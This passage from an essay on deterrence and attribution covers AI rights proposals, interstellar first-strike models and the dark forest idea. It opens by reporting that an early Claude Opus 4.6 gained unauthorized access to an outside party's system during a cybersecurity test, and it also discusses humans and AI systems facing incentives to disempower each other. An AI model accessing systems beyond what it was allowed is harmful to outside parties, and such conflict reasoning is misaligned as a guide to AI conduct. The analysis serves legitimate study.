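An earlier incident took even longer to find. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorized access to an outside party's system during a cybersecurity test. The model's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the model to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three such incidents but missed the batch containing this fourth one. Staff found that batch in August while assembling transcripts for METR, which evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

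Anthropic already had the records in the January case, but finding the incident took about seven months because nobody had looked in the right place. Once someone did, there was no doubt about which model was responsible. Evidence must therefore be searched as well as stored. A system repeating the false tip once an hour would have sent it 1,944 times in 81 days.

These are also favorable cases for attribution, because Anthropic was testing its own models and reported itself. Without that report, the Philadelphia police would have had little evidence except the form.

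### Giving AI systems something to lose

A more radical proposal is to increase *C* by letting AI systems own things. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that humans and AI systems will, by default, face a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does best by permanently disempowering or destroying the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace.

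Salib and Goldstein think that giving AI systems only a right not to be needlessly harmed, like the protection the law gives some animals, would change little. They propose giving AI systems the basic rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, which corporations already have. AI systems and humans could then make many small trades over a long period, and a war would end this trade.

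Trade could help keep the peace. Suppose each side gets 3 from peace, 4 from attacking a peaceful opponent, 0 from being the victim and 1 from a war that both sides start. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does. But if trade gives each side another 0.5 for every year of peace, and both expect ten years of it, peace is worth 8 and a surprise attack is still worth 4, so neither has a reason to break the peace.

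In this example, even with trade, a side that expects an attack gets 1 by attacking and 0 by holding back, so two sides that fear each other can still end up at war. To avoid this, each has to believe that the other values the trade and intends to keep trading.

Another reason for doubt is that as AI systems become more capable, people may have less to offer that an AI system could not make for itself, and the trade that keeps the peace would lose its value. A fine can take only what the system owns, as with Shavell's judgment-proof defendants, and the system could also use its property to pay for an attack. A court would also need to know which of a thousand identical copies owns the bank account, so the proposal probably depends on something like agent IDs.

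Unlike better forensics, the proposal is meant to give an AI system something to lose, which punishment requires. But property, such as a bank account, might not matter to the system, because that depends on what the system wants.

### Retaliation across light-years

Interstellar distances delay punishment even when everyone agrees on who the attacker is. Suppose nothing can travel faster than light, and a civilization 200 light-years away launches a weapon at Earth in 2026 at nearly that speed. The weapon arrives around 2226, and retaliation reaches the attacker around 2426 at the earliest. If the attacker values each year 1 percent less than the year before, a punishment 400 years away carries less than 2 percent of the weight of an immediate one. But the delay does not matter to a civilization that cares equally about all its generations.

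Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, argues that the same delay should also worry the attacker. Even if a million civilizations were spread evenly through the galaxy, neighbors would be about 200 light-years apart, so an attacker would strike a target 400 years more advanced than the one it had seen. With 100,000 civilizations, the difference would be almost 900 years. By then, the target might have colonies unknown to the attacker.

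Blocking the weapon would be very difficult. Korhonen calculates that a one-ton object moving at half the speed of light carries the energy of 3.3 billion tons of TNT, about half the world's nuclear stockpile. A telescope as sensitive as Hubble might detect a slower but much heavier probe 12 to 24 hours before it arrived. Offense therefore dominates under the denial-based definition, and Korhonen relies on the threat of punishment to deter attacks.

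To escape punishment, an attacker would have to identify all the important targets, hit them hard enough, permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate, and have no other civilization step in. Korhonen multiplies the chances of these four conditions to get the attacker's chance of escape. If each is 95 percent, the chance of punishment is 18.5 percent. If each is 90 percent, it is 34 percent. Since retaliation could devastate a whole planet, he thinks either risk would make a rational attacker cautious.

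The formula leaves out attribution. It treats every failure by the attacker as leading to punishment, which assumes that survivors or witnesses work out where the attack came from and are able and willing to respond. If they had a one in four chance of identifying the source and responding, the 18.5 percent would fall to less than 5 percent.

Korhonen also underestimates how long survivors would need to recover. He writes that 5,000 people growing at 1 percent a year would become seven billion in little more than 700 years. At that rate it would take about 1,400 years; doing it in 700 would require 2 percent growth. His point still stands, because even 1,400 years is a short respite for an attacker that wanted safety for tens of thousands of years.

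### Rivals nobody has seen

The "dark forest" takes its name from a 2008 novel by the Chinese writer Liu Cixin. The idea is that any civilization that detects another should destroy it at once, because it cannot know the other's intentions and might not get a second chance. A Hobbesian trap is a situation in which each side attacks only because it fears the other will.

Kuusela and Roy (2024), in *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, tested the idea in a computer simulation. Each civilization's technology grows over time, which extends how far it can see and strike. On its turn it can attack, hide or do nothing. Selfish civilizations always produced a warlike universe, and even civilizations that preferred not to destroy others sometimes attacked when they were unsure what a growing neighbor intended.

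This result depends on assumptions that remove almost every source of punishment. Kuusela and Roy assume that all civilizations know where the others are, that attacks arrive instantly, and that an attack on a weaker civilization always destroys it, leaving no survivors to take revenge. Civilizations observe the outcomes of their own attacks and of attacks on them, but bystanders don't observe who attacked whom. Kuusela and Roy also assume that nobody retaliates for its own sake. The main reason not to attack is moral, and it doesn't affect selfish civilizations.

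Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, instead considers a civilization that has located one neighbor but can never be sure that it has found everyone nearby. The civilization wants to survive for as long as possible, and it can strike the neighbor, collaborate with it or do neither. Unseen parties may attack the civilization, help it or destroy the neighbor, and their choice may depend on what the civilization does.

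Suppose striking would be the best choice if nobody unseen acted. Dam proves that it remains best under every possible belief about the unseen parties only if the chance that one of them acts, *w*, satisfies

*w* ≤ *m* / (*m* + *a*(*n* − 1))

Time runs in steps, and *n* is the number of steps after the first. The chance of surviving a step in which nobody attacks is *a*, and *m* is how many more steps the civilization expects to survive by striking than by choosing the alternative. The term *a*(*n* − 1) is the most that unseen parties could shift the comparison toward the alternative.

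In Dam's example, the neighbor is certain to attack at every step, and each attack has a 99 percent chance of success. A first strike has a 90 percent chance of destroying the neighbor, and *a* is 0.9. Over two later steps, striking gives an expected 2.63 steps of survival and doing neither gives 1.91, so *m* is about 0.72 and the limit on *w* is 44.5 percent. Over two hundred later steps, the limit falls to 3.9 percent because unseen parties have more time to affect the outcome. The limit is below one half for every choice, including collaboration.

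Distance raises the limit by delaying any response. Over six later steps, the limit is about 40 percent if unseen parties can respond in the first step, and 77 percent if none can respond before the fifth. The civilization cannot know that no one can respond before the fifth step, since it might have missed someone close by.

| | Kuusela and Roy | Korhonen | Dam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who might respond to an attack | Known civilizations | Survivors and undetected witnesses | The neighbor and an unknown number of others |
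| Delay | None | At least the travel time of light | Longer for more distant parties |
| Can the target survive? | Not if it is weaker | Possibly | Possibly |
| Conclusion | Selfish civilizations attack | Unprovoked attacks are a bad gamble | The neighbor's behavior alone cannot justify striking or holding back |

In Dam's result, a *w* of 50 percent means only that some belief about the unseen parties, possibly a far-fetched one, favors another choice over attacking. It does not mean that attacking is usually a mistake. The civilization should hold back if the unseen parties mostly punish aggressors, but striking may still be best if they mostly prey on the weak. Dam also constructs a case in which striking protects the civilization by revealing it to a weak enemy. The weak enemy attacks first and usually fails. A much stronger enemy, now less sure that the civilization will still be there,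 uses its only attack elsewhere. The civilization survives an expected 4.87 of seven steps, compared with 1.97 if it does nothing.

The deterrence models that governments might use have the same gap. Dam examined 16 treatments of when to strike first and found that ten, including the model of Baliga and colleagues, assume a known set of players. That assumption is reasonable for cyberattacks between a few states, but less so for pathogens, since a government cannot list everyone who could make one.

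Some hypothetical weapons would leave nobody to punish the attacker. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* considers false vacuum decay, a speculative process in which a bubble expanding at the speed of light would destroy every particle in its path. If physics allows a single rogue star system to start one, punishment afterwards "won't suffice". Forethought's alternative is surveillance by superintelligent AI. A warning from a probe 200 light-years away would take 200 years to arrive, so the AI watching the probe would have to travel with it and be able to stop it without consulting anyone at home.
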